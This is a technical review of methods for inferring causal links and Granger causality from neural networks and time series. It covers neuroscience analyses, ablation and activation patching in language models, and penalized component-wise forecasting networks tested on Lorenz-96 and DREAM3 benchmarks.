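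No single analysis recovered the whole network. When Asadpour and Wong-Lin combined the links from correct and wrong choices and from both alignments, they recovered most of the true connections. They missed some connections where units were barely active, and most of the false ones they found were indirect influences. They compared the recovered wiring with the true wiring but didn't calculate an accuracy score, so it's hard to tell how much better than chance the result is. A researcher who didn't know the true wiring would have had little reason to trust the 100-millisecond windows over the longer ones. Asadpour and Wong-Lin suggest using the method for initial exploration, and they did not test it on standard deep networks.

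Neuroscientists had already tried similar analyses, for example in *Causal Measures of Structure and Plasticity in Simulated and Living Neural Networks* (Cadotte, DeMarse and colleagues, 2008). One difficulty is that brain circuits keep working even when their properties change substantially. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses a finding by Kispersky and colleagues that the mechanisms behind this robustness make Granger analysis fail.

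Transfer entropy also requires the analyst to make difficult choices. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) applies a version of it to simulated networks of neurons. The method scores every ordered pair of neurons, which typically produces an almost fully connected network, so the analyst has to pick a threshold score for keeping a connection. The relationship between the inferred network's density and the real network's density depends strongly on the average length of the axons, the fibres that carry the neurons' signals.

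### A microprocessor as a test case

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers know what every part of the chip does, and the simulation tracks all 3,510 of its switching transistors. Jonas and Kording treated the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

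The Granger analysis used the transistors' switching averaged within five regions, much as an electrode picks up the combined activity of nearby neurons. The processor is deterministic, but these averages leave out most of its state, so forecasts based on them can still have errors for the analysis to compare.

The analysis correctly found that the decoder, which interprets instructions, influences the status bits, and that the registers influence the accumulator (both hold data during a computation). But for Donkey Kong it also found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording concluded that the analysis gave only limited insight into how the processor works. Even correctly finding that one region influences another doesn't explain what either of them computes.

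They also ran an experiment that is nearly impossible in most brains. They forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. This stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors and had no effect for 1,565. For 186 transistors, it stopped only one game. For some of these, that game was Donkey Kong, but the transistors only help carry out simple operations, such as addition, that the game happened to need. The experiment reliably shows that a game fails without a transistor, but not what the transistor does.

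### Changing units directly

Researchers run similar experiments on artificial networks. In ablation, they replace a unit's output with zero, its average or its value on another input, as *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes. This is masking applied inside the network, and the replacement value matters here too. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites evidence that the ablation method affects how well an explanation scores.

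In activation patching, researchers copy a unit's value from one run of the network into another. Suppose a language model reads "Alice and John went to a shop, and John gave a drink to" and predicts "Alice". When Mary replaces Alice in the text, the model predicts "Mary". If copying one attention head's output from the first run into the second changes the answer to "Alice", that head helps carry information about who should get the drink.

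For the units A and C above, the equivalent experiment is to raise A by 1 and measure the change in C. The average change is 1 at every noise level, including zero. The analyst sets A, so a common cause can't explain the result, and the series don't have to be stationary.

With observation, an analyst can use one set of recordings to test every pair of units. Mechanistic Validity therefore recommends it as an efficient way to find candidate links. This advantage is limited, because ablating each of n units once while recording all the others takes only n ablations per input. An analyst needs many more experiments only to separate direct effects from indirect ones.

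Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often draw causal conclusions about language models that go beyond their evidence. They note that observations establish only associations. Interventions provide stronger evidence but can also mislead. For example, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* describes cases where patching part of a unit's activity changed the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

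Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components responsible for a behaviour. A circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour when the rest of the network receives values from a different input. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

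### Gating attention heads

Several components of a network can do the same job, so ablating one may have little effect. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) address this in *Causal Head Gating* by testing all of a language model's attention heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, keep the model's weights fixed, and train the gates to make the model better at predicting text from a given task.

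They train the gates once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. This separates three kinds of head:

| Kind of head | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: helps with the task | high | high |
| Interfering: makes performance worse | low | low |
| Irrelevant: has little effect | high | low |

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. As predicted, the models got worse when they ablated facilitating heads, got better when they ablated interfering ones, and barely changed when they ablated irrelevant ones. This check is similar to how the gates were trained, since setting a head's gate to zero ablates it. The scores also agreed strongly with results from activation patching.

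About 26% of heads were facilitating for questions about syntax, 27% for common sense and 53% for mathematics. But retraining the gates with a different random seed often changed which heads these were. For syntax, between 68% and 73% of a model's heads were facilitating in at least one of ten runs, but no more than 1.5% were in all ten. For mathematics, between 18% and 38% were facilitating in all ten runs.

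The language model was the same in every run, so these differences come from the gates. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads that can each perform the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. A single arrow from one unit to another doesn't show this dependence. Head gating also measures each head's effect on the model's predictions, not on other heads.

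### Does a head carry the computation?

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how much researchers can conclude about a head from the usual experiments. He distinguished four kinds of evidence:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages performance on the task.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can identify the task from the head's activity.
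- **Repair:** after an ablation, restoring the head's original activity in the same text undoes the damage.
- **Transfer:** copying the head's activity into another text makes the model perform the original computation there.

Quirke studied how Qwen2.5-7B adds and subtracts clock times. Ablating a set of five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other types of question. Restoring the leading head's activity while the model was processing the question repaired 82% of the damage from ablating that head. By these tests, the head might seem to store the instruction to add.

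Quirke then copied the head's activity from an addition question into a subtraction question. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but the corresponding rise was 1.338 in a control where both questions asked for the same operation. The head's activity therefore carried something general about the text rather than a specific instruction to add.

Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of 15 model-task combinations, using three models, and found no clean transfer. This doesn't prove that the models lack such instructions. The method did detect a known task signal when the question didn't specify the task, raising the success rate from 27% to 80%, but the same signal couldn't override an explicit instruction. In a small network that Quirke trained for the purpose, a similar method overrode the instruction in one of three training runs. The models may also store the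 operation outside the heads he tested.

### Time-series tests on language models

In 2025 and 2026, published studies still rarely used Granger causality or transfer entropy to trace influence between a language model's internal activations. In a theoretical paper, *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, Bai (2025) interprets next-token prediction as a form of Granger-style inference, which concerns the text a model predicts rather than the influence of one unit on another. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) models how concepts in a network's activity relate to one another at the same token and across successive tokens.

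Lee, Hwang and colleagues come closer to a Granger analysis in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025). They studied a theory from psychology in which symptoms keep a disorder going by reinforcing one another. In each of twelve language models, they identified patterns of activity corresponding to twelve symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt and risk-seeking.

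They then created a time series by having each model answer the same 30 questions 50 times. When answering a question, the model saw only its previous answers to the other 29. One round could therefore affect the next only through the text. For the first 25 rounds, Lee and colleagues artificially strengthened one pattern, and for the last 25 they left the model alone. They analyzed the recordings with J-PCMCI+, which tests whether one series still depends on another's past after accounting for other series. The method can also combine data from different interventions.

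The depression patterns mostly reinforced one another, and so did the mania patterns. Links between the two groups were fewer and mostly weak or negative. Many of the patterns stayed active after the intervention ended. The inferred links were denser in larger models.

This experiment avoids several of the problems above. The rounds are real moments in time, influence can run in either direction between any two patterns, and the interventions provide evidence that recordings alone could not. But a "guilt" pattern in one round affects a "low mood" pattern in the next because the model writes guilty answers and then reads them, so the links don't describe the wiring inside the model. Lee and colleagues discuss alternative explanations, including that the model is simply keeping its answers consistent in meaning, and argue that these either complement their interpretation or fit the data less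 well.

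## How are networks built so that the series they use can be read off?

Masking, shuffling and differentiation all examine a network after training. Researchers who fit a network to learn what drives what in their data can also design it so that its weights show which series it uses. Most give each input series its own group of weights and add a training penalty for using that group. If training sets the whole group to zero, the forecast can't depend on that series.

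### One network per series

*Neural Granger Causality* (Tank, Covert and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design that most of these methods follow. It defines Granger causality through a function instead of through forecast errors. Let gᵢ be the function that forecasts series i from the past of every series. Series j does not Granger-cause series i if gᵢ gives the same forecast whatever the past of j is. For a fitted network, this definition describes which series the model's forecasts depend on. It applies to the data only if the network has learned the function that produced them.

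A joint network makes the condition hard to check. Suppose x drives y but not z. The forecast of y needs x, so some first-layer weights on x must be nonzero. The same hidden units also feed the forecast of z, so the later weights together determine whether x affects that forecast. Tank and colleagues saw no simple condition on the weights that would let x affect one output but not another. They also objected that a joint network uses the same lags for every forecast, although each series may depend on different ones.

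They used a component-wise network, which has a separate network to forecast each series. In the network for z, the weights leaving x are used only to forecast z, so they can all be zero. The feedforward version, cMLP, receives the last K values of every series. The recurrent version, cLSTM, is a long short-term memory network, which has gates that control what it keeps and forgets. It reads one time step at a time and needs no maximum lag.

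### The group lasso

For each target series i, training minimizes

Σₜ (xᵢ,ₜ − gᵢ(past of all series))² + λ (‖W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖ + … + ‖Wₚ‖)

where Wⱼ contains all the first-layer weights that leave series j, at every lag. Its length ‖Wⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and λ sets the price of using a series. Statisticians call this penalty the group lasso. A penalty on squared weights would become negligible near zero, so the network would save almost nothing by removing a small weight. The group lasso charges the same price per unit of length all the way down, which makes it worth removing a series that barely helps.

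For example, a network might forecast a series y from one lag each of x and y through two hidden units. If the weights leaving y are 0.6 and 0.8, and those leaving x are 0.03 and 0.04, the two groups of weights have lengths 1 and 0.05, so the penalty is 1.05λ.

Ordinary gradient descent would usually leave the weights on x small but not zero. Tank and colleagues instead used proximal gradient descent, which alternates two steps:

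1. Adjust all the weights to reduce the forecasting error, with step size γ, and ignore the penalty.
2. Multiply each first-layer group by 1 − γλ ÷ ‖Wⱼ‖, or by zero if that number is negative.

If the weights above are the result of the first step and γλ is 0.1, the second step multiplies the y group by 0.9, which gives 0.54 and 0.72. The x group's length is less than 0.1, so both of its weights become exactly zero. They can become nonzero again only if the error falls at a rate greater than λ as they grow. If they are still zero when training ends, the conclusion is that x does not Granger-cause y. A second network, trained to forecast x, is used to test the link from y to x in the same way.

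If all the weights in a series' group are zero, the forecast does not depend on that series. The forecast may also not depend on a series whose weights are nonzero, because their effects can cancel, as in the first section's example of two identical units with opposite effects. Tank and colleagues argued that the penalty discourages such arrangements, since these weights would increase the penalty without changing the forecast.

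### First results

The standard test is Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with its variables arranged in a ring:

dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂) xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ + F

Each variable depends on itself and three neighbours, so the correct links are known. A larger forcing constant F makes the system more chaotic. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With 20 variables, 1,000 time steps and F = 40, the cMLP scored 0.955 and the cLSTM 0.944. With 250 steps, they scored 0.840 and 0.751.

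Tank and colleagues also tried something close to Granger's original comparison. They trained LSTMs on all the series, trained new ones with each series left out in turn, and recorded how much the loss rose. The AUROC was between 0.479 and 0.511 in every setting. They blamed overfitting and redundancy, since the remaining series may preserve the missing one's signal.

Redundancy is a plausible explanation for Lorenz-96, which has no noise. It is less convincing for the linear data, where the comparison also failed. Each true link in that data had a coefficient of 0.1, so leaving out a true cause should raise the error variance by only about 1% if the series are equally variable. Two training runs of the same LSTM could easily differ by more than that. We can therefore infer little from the failure about how well Granger's comparison works when it uses well-regularized forecasters.

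The researchers then applied both networks to DREAM3, a benchmark of simulated gene activity with 100 genes and 46 runs of 21 time points each. The cLSTM had a higher AUROC than the earlier methods on all five of the benchmark's gene networks. In recordings of people exercising, the cLSTM linked each knee to the other. This makes sense for running in place, but it can't be checked because the true links aren't known.

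### Penalty strength and lag

The penalty strength, λ, determines which links remain. In the first section's autoregression, x has a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 0.4. A linear forecaster that minimizes the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights gives x a weight of 0.4 − λ/2, so the link disappears once λ reaches 0.8. If x were recorded in smaller units that made its values ten times larger, the coefficient would be 0.04 and the link would remain until λ reached 8. Rescaling all the series to the same variance can remove this dependence on units.

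In one of Tank and colleagues' demonstrations on linear data, a λ of 0.000409 produced false links and overestimated some lags, while 0.000794 gave an almost perfect result. The AUROC doesn't reflect this sensitivity because they calculated it by sweeping λ over a range. A good score means that some λ separates true links from false ones fairly well, but it doesn't show which one. To get a single graph of links, they suggested choosing λ by cross-validation, which tests forecasts on data held out from training. The λ that forecasts best doesn't necessarily give the most accurate graph.

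The maximum lag matters too. Tank and colleagues compared the group lasso with a mixed penalty, which also charges for each lag separately, and a hierarchical penalty, which charges more for longer lags. The hierarchical penalty adds up the lengths of nested groups: all lags, then lags 2 and above, then lags 3 and above, and so on. With a maximum lag of 5, a weight at lag 5 counts in five groups and a weight at lag 1 in only one. These are the AUROCs on Lorenz-96 data with F = 20:

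| Penalty | Maximum lag 5 | Maximum lag 10 | Maximum lag 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group lasso | 0.881 | 0.825 | 0.805 |
| Mixed | 0.901 | 0.854 | 0.833 |
| Hierarchical | 0.955 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

The hierarchical penalty makes it safe to allow more lags than necessary. The penalty suits Lorenz-96, where each variable responds quickly to its neighbours, but it makes a real effect harder to find if the effect appears only after a long delay.

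### Evading the penalty

In *Granger Causality using Neural Networks* (2022), Horváth, Sultan and Ombao pointed out that a network may be able to reduce the penalty without giving up any input. Suppose it multiplies x by a first-layer weight of 1 and later multiplies the result by 0.4. By the rescaling described in the first section, weights of 0.01 and 40 can produce the same forecast. The penalty applies only to the first weight, so it falls by 99%. Limiting the later weights reduces this problem.

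Their solution is to divide the vector of weights leaving each series by its length and give the series a separate multiplier, vⱼ. The penalty applies to vⱼ, which the network can no longer shrink without weakening the effect of the series. With ReLU units, every layer needs this normalization. Horváth and colleagues also gave each lag its own multiplier. These multipliers show which lags a recurrent network uses, which can't be read from its weights alone because it applies the same weights at every time step.

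They trained with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts its step sizes. Adam is convenient, but it produces small multipliers instead of exact zeros, so the analyst has to pick a threshold. For brain recordings from a patient with epilepsy, Horváth and colleagues rescaled the scores for each target channel so that its weakest source scored 0 and its strongest scored 1, and kept links above 0.5. This rule always gives a channel at least one source, even if no source improves the forecast.

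In tests by Horváth and colleagues, a penalized linear autoregression identified links surprisingly well. On Lorenz-96 data with 1,500 time steps, it had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.999 for the cMLP, but its forecasts were almost always the worst. They explain that a link only needs to reduce the error enough to outweigh the penalty, so a model can find the right inputs without predicting well from them. On the first *E. coli* network in DREAM3, the linear model had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.292, compared with 0.467 for their best neural network.

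### Economy statistical recurrent units

An LSTM has many parameters, and data for causal questions are often scarce. *Economy Statistical Recurrent Units For Inferring Nonlinear Granger Causality* (Khanna and Tan, 2019) replaces the LSTM with a simpler recurrent network, the statistical recurrent unit (SRU). An SRU computes features of the incoming data and keeps running averages of them at several speeds, so that the faster averages follow the latest values while the slower ones retain older history. The network combines these averages into a forecast and also uses them to compute the next features.

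Khanna and Tan kept one network per series and the group lasso on the input weights, and made two changes to produce the economy version, eSRU. First, a fixed random matrix compresses the averages before the network feeds them back. Ten features at four speeds give 40 averages, so a standard feedback layer that produces ten values has 40 × 10 + 10 = 410 trainable parameters. Compressing the averages to five numbers reduces this to 5 × 10 + 10 = 60 for a single layer. Random compression can preserve most of the information if the averages are strongly related to one another. In a comparison, training the matrix gave no clear advantage over leaving it random.

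The second change adds another group penalty, this time on the weights that combine the averages into output features. The penalty pushes each output feature to depend on only a few of the original features, so it should respond to particular series at particular times.

On Lorenz-96 data with ten variables, 250 time steps and F = 10, eSRU had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.93 for the cMLP, 0.90 for the cLSTM and 0.84 for the ordinary SRU. With F = 40, both kinds of SRU reached at least 0.99, while the cMLP scored 0.85. Khanna and Tan were surprised that their networks did worse at F = 10, where the system is less chaotic, and suggested that they had regularized the networks too little there. On simulated brain scans, eSRU scored 0.84, only slightly above the cMLP's 0.81. Khanna and Tan tried a different range of input penalties for each dataset and chose most of the other training settings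 by cross-validation.

### Coefficients that change over time

A group length is never negative, so it can't show whether one series raises or lowers another. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, addressed this with a generalized vector autoregression, or GVAR:

xₜ = Ψ₁(xₜ₋₁) xₜ₋₁ + Ψ₂(xₜ₋₂) xₜ₋₂ + … + Ψ_K(xₜ₋K) xₜ₋K + eₜ

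Here xₜ contains the values of all p series at time t. An ordinary vector autoregression has a fixed table of coefficients for each lag. In GVAR, a neural network Ψₖ instead computes the table for lag k from the data at that lag. The entry in row i and column j is the coefficient of series j in the forecast of series i.

For example, if the forecast is 0.4x², the coefficient could be 0.4x, which the model multiplies by x. This coefficient has the same sign as x. It differs from the derivative, 0.8x, so a GVAR coefficient doesn't measure how the forecast responds to a small change in x.

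The training loss adds two penalties to the forecasting error, one for large coefficients and one for changes in the coefficients from one time step to the next. If the second penalty is strong enough, the coefficients stop changing and GVAR becomes a linear autoregression.

To get one score per link, Marcinkevičs and Vogt summarize the coefficients over time:

score of j → i = largest over lags k of [median over times t of |coefficient of series j for series i at lag k and time t|]

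Suppose the coefficients at lag 1 are 0.1, −0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.2 over five time steps. Their median absolute value is 0.2. If the coefficients at lag 2 are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.9, their median absolute value is 0, so the score is 0.2. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative effects from cancelling. But the median is 0 for any effect that is absent more than half the time, however strong it is when present.

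The score can also depend on how the network divides an interaction between coefficients. To forecast x₁x₂, it could give x₁ a coefficient of x₂ and give x₂ a coefficient of zero, although the forecast depends on both. In this symmetric case, the penalty that Marcinkevičs and Vogt used is lower when the two coefficients share the product, but the formula itself doesn't guarantee that they will.

GVAR's scores are not exactly zero, so it needs a threshold. Marcinkevičs and Vogt choose one by running time backwards. If j drives i in the original data, they expect i to appear to drive j in the reversed data. Their procedure is as follows:

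1. Fit one model to the original data and another to the reversed data, and calculate both tables of scores.
2. Swap rows and columns in the reversed table, so that both should show the same links.
3. Turn both tables into graphs at a range of thresholds, each time keeping the same share of links in both.
4. Use the threshold at which the two graphs agree best.

Marcinkevičs and Vogt measure agreement by balanced accuracy, which averages the graphs' rates of agreement on present links and on absent links. A graph with every possible link, no links or only links from each series to itself would be stable for trivial reasons, so its agreement is set to zero. The procedure therefore can't show that the series are unrelated. A proof supports time reversal for linear autoregressions, but for nonlinear ones Marcinkevičs and Vogt call their procedure a heuristic.

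They tested the methods on Lorenz-96 data with 20 variables, 500 time steps and F = 40. Each variable has 19 possible causes other than itself, of which three are real. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the accuracy and balanced accuracy they reported.

| Method | AUROC | True links found | Absent links reported as present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 0.745 | 18% | 1% |
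| cMLP | 0.979 | 98% | 37% |
| cLSTM | 0.661 | 38% | 7% |
| eSRU | 0.934 | 91% | 14% |
| GVAR | 0.970 | 80% | 3% |

The cMLP ranked the links best, but counting every nonzero group as a link gave it many false links. It was correct for 68% of the pairs, while a graph with no links would have been correct for 84%. GVAR's threshold worked much better here. However, Marcinkevičs and Vogt tuned every method's settings, including the penalties, against the true graph, which nobody has for real data.

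The cLSTM had scored 0.878 in Tank and colleagues' test, with the same F and numbers of variables and time steps. Marcinkevičs and Vogt say such gaps are partly due to differences in evaluation. Their evaluation left out self-links, which are usually the easiest to find.

GVAR's clearest advantage was in finding the signs of effects. In simulated populations where predators reduce prey and prey support predators, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.932 for positive links and 0.999 for negative ones. The signs of the cMLP's weights were also informative, scoring 0.889 and 0.846, but eSRU scored 0.501 and 0.650. On simulated brain scans, GVAR's AUROC was only 0.687, compared with 0.812 for TCDF, an attention-based method. GVAR also needs a lot of memory, because each of its networks has p² outputs.

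### Penalizing derivatives in a joint network

*Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality* returns to a single joint network, JRNGC. It applies the penalty to the input-output Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input. This table has a separate entry for every target, source and lag. In the example where x drives y but not z, the derivative of the y forecast with respect to x can be large while that of the z forecast is zero, even though both forecasts use the same hidden units.

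The design also prevents the rescaling trick that Horváth and colleagues described. Weights of 1 and 0.4 give the same derivative as weights of 0.01 and 40, so switching between them has no benefit. Because the Jacobian treats lags as separate inputs, it can also show which lags an LSTM uses.

JRNGC has two versions. One penalizes the absolute values of the derivatives, a penalty that is slow to compute with many series. The other penalizes their squares, which it estimates quickly by differentiating random combinations of the outputs instead of each output in turn. Squared penalties shrink derivatives without making them exactly zero, so the second version needs a threshold to produce a graph.

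On linear data with 100 series, the absolute-value version had an AUROC of 1.000 and the squared version 0.984, compared with 0.940 for the cMLP. On Lorenz-96 data with ten variables and F = 40, the scores were 0.995, 0.992 and 0.984. DREAM3 was much harder for every method:

| AUROC on DREAM3 | cMLP | cLSTM | eSRU | JRNGC, squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* 1 | 0.644 | 0.629 | 0.660 | 0.666 |
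| *E. coli* 2 | 0.568 | 0.609 | 0.629 | 0.678 |
| Yeast 1 | 0.585 | 0.579 | 0.627 | 0.650 |
| Yeast 2 | 0.506 | 0.519 | 0.557 | 0.597 |
| Yeast 3 | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.550 | 0.560 |

The figures for the first three methods come from Khanna and Tan's experiments. JRNGC had the highest score in each row of the table, but no method scored far above guessing on the last two yeast networks. Only 1% to 6% of the possible links are real, so a graph built from these rankings would contain many false links.

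The penalty can also improve forecasts. On Lorenz-96 data with F = 40, it raised the training loss from 0.0047 to 0.0197 but lowered the test loss from 0.1088 to 0.0830. The method's developers argue that accurate forecasting and correct links support each other. That may be true within one kind of network, but Horváth and colleagues' linear model ranked the links well even though it forecast poorly.

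### UnCLe and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

*UnCLe* (Bi, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shares most of the network between series but keeps the links between them in tables of weights that can be read directly. A network called the Uncoupler converts each series separately into several channels, using the same parameters for every series. Each channel has its own table, which predicts the next value for every series from the current values of all of them. Another shared network, the Recoupler, converts the predicted channels back into forecasts of the series. Information can pass between series only through the tables, so a link whose weight is zero in all of them is absent from the model.

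UnCLe penalizes the absolute values of the weights in these tables and can find the links in two ways. The faster way takes the root mean square of each link's weights across the channels. The other shuffles one series in time and measures how much the error for every other series rises at each time step. This gives a separate graph for each time step, so it can follow links that come and go. Bi and colleagues consider shuffling generally more accurate because it uses the whole model. They report that UnCLe outperformed existing methods on standard benchmarks and tracked changing links in simulated data and recordings of human motion.

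Shuffling a series can reduce the error at a single time step by chance, and UnCLe counts such reductions as zero. This inflates weak links when an analyst averages the scores over time. Suppose a linear forecaster gives a series a coefficient of 0.01, and the series and the noise are both normally distributed with variance 1. Shuffling raises the squared error by 0.0002 on average. With the negative changes set to zero, the average is about 0.009, or 45 times as large. The order of the links may stay the same, but the gap between weak and strong ones shrinks.

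In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, each connection has a learned curve instead of a single weight, and each unit adds up the outputs of the curves that reach it. Component-wise versions penalize all the curves leaving a series as a group. If they all become flat, the forecast doesn't depend on that series. With one layer, an analyst can plot the curves and see, for instance, that the effect of x is a parabola. But one layer can only add separate effects, so a product such as x₁x₂ needs a second layer, which makes the individual curves harder to interpret. The first layer's curves can then also shrink while the second layer compensates, as weights can in an ordinary network.

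### What happens to redundant inputs

A penalty changes which inputs the network uses, so the resulting graph may not describe a network trained without the penalty. Suppose series b is always half of series a, and the next value of the target equals the current value of a. A linear network's forecast, ua + vb, is then perfect whenever u + v/2 = 1.

| Training | Weight on a | Weight on b |
|---|---|---|
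| No penalty, gradient descent from zero weights | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Weak penalty on absolute weights | about 1 | 0 |
| Weak penalty on squared weights | about 0.8 | about 0.4 |

The unpenalized network gets a fifth of its forecast from b. The absolute penalty, which is the group lasso with one weight per group, removes b because using only a gives the same forecast with a smaller penalty. If b were twice a instead of half, it would keep b and remove a. If both series were rescaled to equal variance, every split of the weight between them would have the same penalty, so chance details of the sample or the training would determine the split. The two versions of JRNGC would disagree about b for the same reason, since the derivatives of a linear network are its weights.

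By Granger's own comparison, neither series causes the target, because neither improves a forecast that already includes the other. The group lasso, however, selects one of them as a cause. This is useful for finding a short list of sufficient inputs, but leaving b off the list doesn't mean that b is unrelated to the target or that another accurate forecaster would not use it.

The JRNGC paper compares the same networks with and without the squared penalty. On simulated brain scans, the simplest network's AUROC was 0.898 with the penalty and 0.764 without it, so the penalty substantially changed how the derivatives ranked the links. On Lorenz-96, a network with five extra layers scored 0.999 with the penalty and 0.995 without it. Even these similar scores don't show that the two networks use their inputs in the same way. To find out what an existing unpenalized forecaster depends on, an analyst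 has to test that forecaster rather than a penalized version of it.

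## Does a network trained only to forecast learn what drives what?

The penalties in the previous section push a network to ignore unnecessary inputs. Two groups of researchers have recently argued that a network trained only to forecast doesn't need these penalties. They reason that if a cause improves the forecast, training for accuracy already rewards the network for using it, so the analyst only has to find out which inputs the network uses.

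### One network, two sets of errors

Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, trained a joint network and looked for the links in its errors instead of its weights. (The latest version of the paper is called *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks*.)

Their method relies on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. Sultan and Ombao leave it on, so the same input produces a slightly different forecast each time. To test whether series g Granger-causes series h, they do the following:

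1. Draw a random dropout pattern for the hidden units.
2. Forecast h across the whole test set using every series, and record the mean squared error.
3. Set the past of g to zero, forecast h again with the same dropout pattern, and record the error.
4. Repeat this for many patterns. The score is the share of patterns in which masking g raised the error.

They also describe a version in which a classifier tries to tell the two sets of errors apart.

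Measuring the errors on test data helps keep irrelevant series from getting high scores. Suppose training leaves a weight of 0.05 on an irrelevant series with variance 1. On new data, that weight adds 0.0025 to the squared error, so masking the series lowers the error and the link correctly gets a low score.

But the score measures how consistently the error rises, not how much. A link scores 1 if the error rises in every pass, whether it rises by 0.1% or doubles. All the passes use the same network and test set, so running more of them doesn't provide more evidence about the data. And because the method masks inputs instead of refitting the network, two redundant inputs can both get high scores.

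Sultan and Ombao first tested the method on three small systems, each with three series and 1,000 time steps. In the chain, A drives B and B drives C. In the fork, A drives both B and C. In the collider, A and B both drive C. The effect of one series on another was tanh |x|, which is the same for x and −x. Over three datasets for each system, the average AUROC was 0.88 ± 0.18 for the chain and 1.00 for the fork and the collider.

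These tests are very small. Without self-links, a chain has two true links and four false ones, so the AUROC depends on only eight comparisons. Two perfect rankings and one with five of the eight comparisons correct would give 0.88 ± 0.18. The fork's common cause is one of the recorded series, so the network can use it.

In larger tests, Sultan and Ombao used linear data with three lags and a 20-variable Lorenz-96 system with 1,000 time steps. They concluded that dropout in the hidden layers and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, were enough for the network to learn the links. They also tried input dropout, which masks whole series at random during training, but found it unnecessary. The Lorenz result is an average over only two runs.

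Tank and colleagues had compared retrained LSTMs on the same kind of system, but the comparison failed, possibly because training runs vary randomly. Sultan and Ombao avoid that variation by using one trained network for both forecasts.

Finally, they analyzed 20 seconds of electrical recordings from the scalps of ten people with Alzheimer's disease and ten healthy people. Links from the frontal region to the temporal and central regions appeared in the healthy group but not in the Alzheimer's group. The true links are unknown, so this result can't show that the method works.

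### A theorem about derivatives

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, provide a mathematical argument. Let p(xᵢ,ₜ | past) be the true probability density of the next value of series i, given the past of all the recorded series. For each series j and lag ℓ, they define

H = average of (∂ log p(xᵢ,ₜ | past) ÷ ∂xⱼ,ₜ₋ℓ)²

This measures how much the whole predicted distribution responds to a small change in one past value. Squaring prevents positive and negative responses from cancelling. The theorem states that H is greater than zero if and only if that past value is a direct cause of the next value of series i. It requires four main assumptions:

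- Some influences may be unrecorded, but once the direct causes are known, these influences must be independent of all the other inputs.
- No series affects another within the same time step.
- The window of past data is long enough to contain every direct cause.
- The data are "faithful" to the causal links, meaning that effects don't cancel so exactly that a real link leaves no statistical trace.

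If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, H is the average squared derivative of the best forecast, divided by the noise variance. The first section's autoregression has a forecast of 0.5y + 0.4x and a noise variance of 1, so H is 0.25 for y and 0.16 for x. If the x term is 0.4x² instead, H for x is 0.64, even though the derivative with respect to x averages zero.

H can also detect effects that a forecast of the mean would miss. Suppose the next value of y is Gaussian with mean zero and variance eˣ. The best forecast is zero for every x, but H is 0.5 because x changes the variance. Wang and colleagues trained their networks to minimize squared error and used the derivatives of the forecast, so their experiments couldn't detect this kind of link.

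The first of the proof's two parts uses only calculus. If the derivative with respect to an input is zero everywhere, changing that input never changes the predicted distribution. H is therefore zero exactly when the input adds no information beyond what the other inputs provide. This applies Granger's idea to the whole distribution instead of the average.

The second part connects information to causes. Under the first three assumptions, an input that isn't a direct cause adds no information once the direct causes are known, so its H is zero. Under the faithfulness assumption, a direct cause must add some information, so its H is positive. All of the causal content comes from these assumptions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that White and Lu had already connected Granger causality to direct causes in 2010, under a similar condition on unrecorded influences. Wang and colleagues add the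 exact equivalence under faithfulness and a quantity that an analyst can estimate from a trained network.

Wang and colleagues say that any model that fits the distribution well enough will work, since nothing in the theorem is specific to transformers. In many settings, a simple convolutional network, which slides small filters along the series, performed about as well as their deep transformer.

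### Reading the links from a transformer

Wang and colleagues treat each value of each series as a separate item in the transformer's input. After training the network, they estimate its dependence on each input with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a forecast among the inputs. The method works back from the output layer by layer, splitting each unit's share of the forecast among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If the forecast is 0.5y + 0.4x, with y = 1 and x = 2, then y gets 0.5 of the total 1.3 and x gets 0.8.

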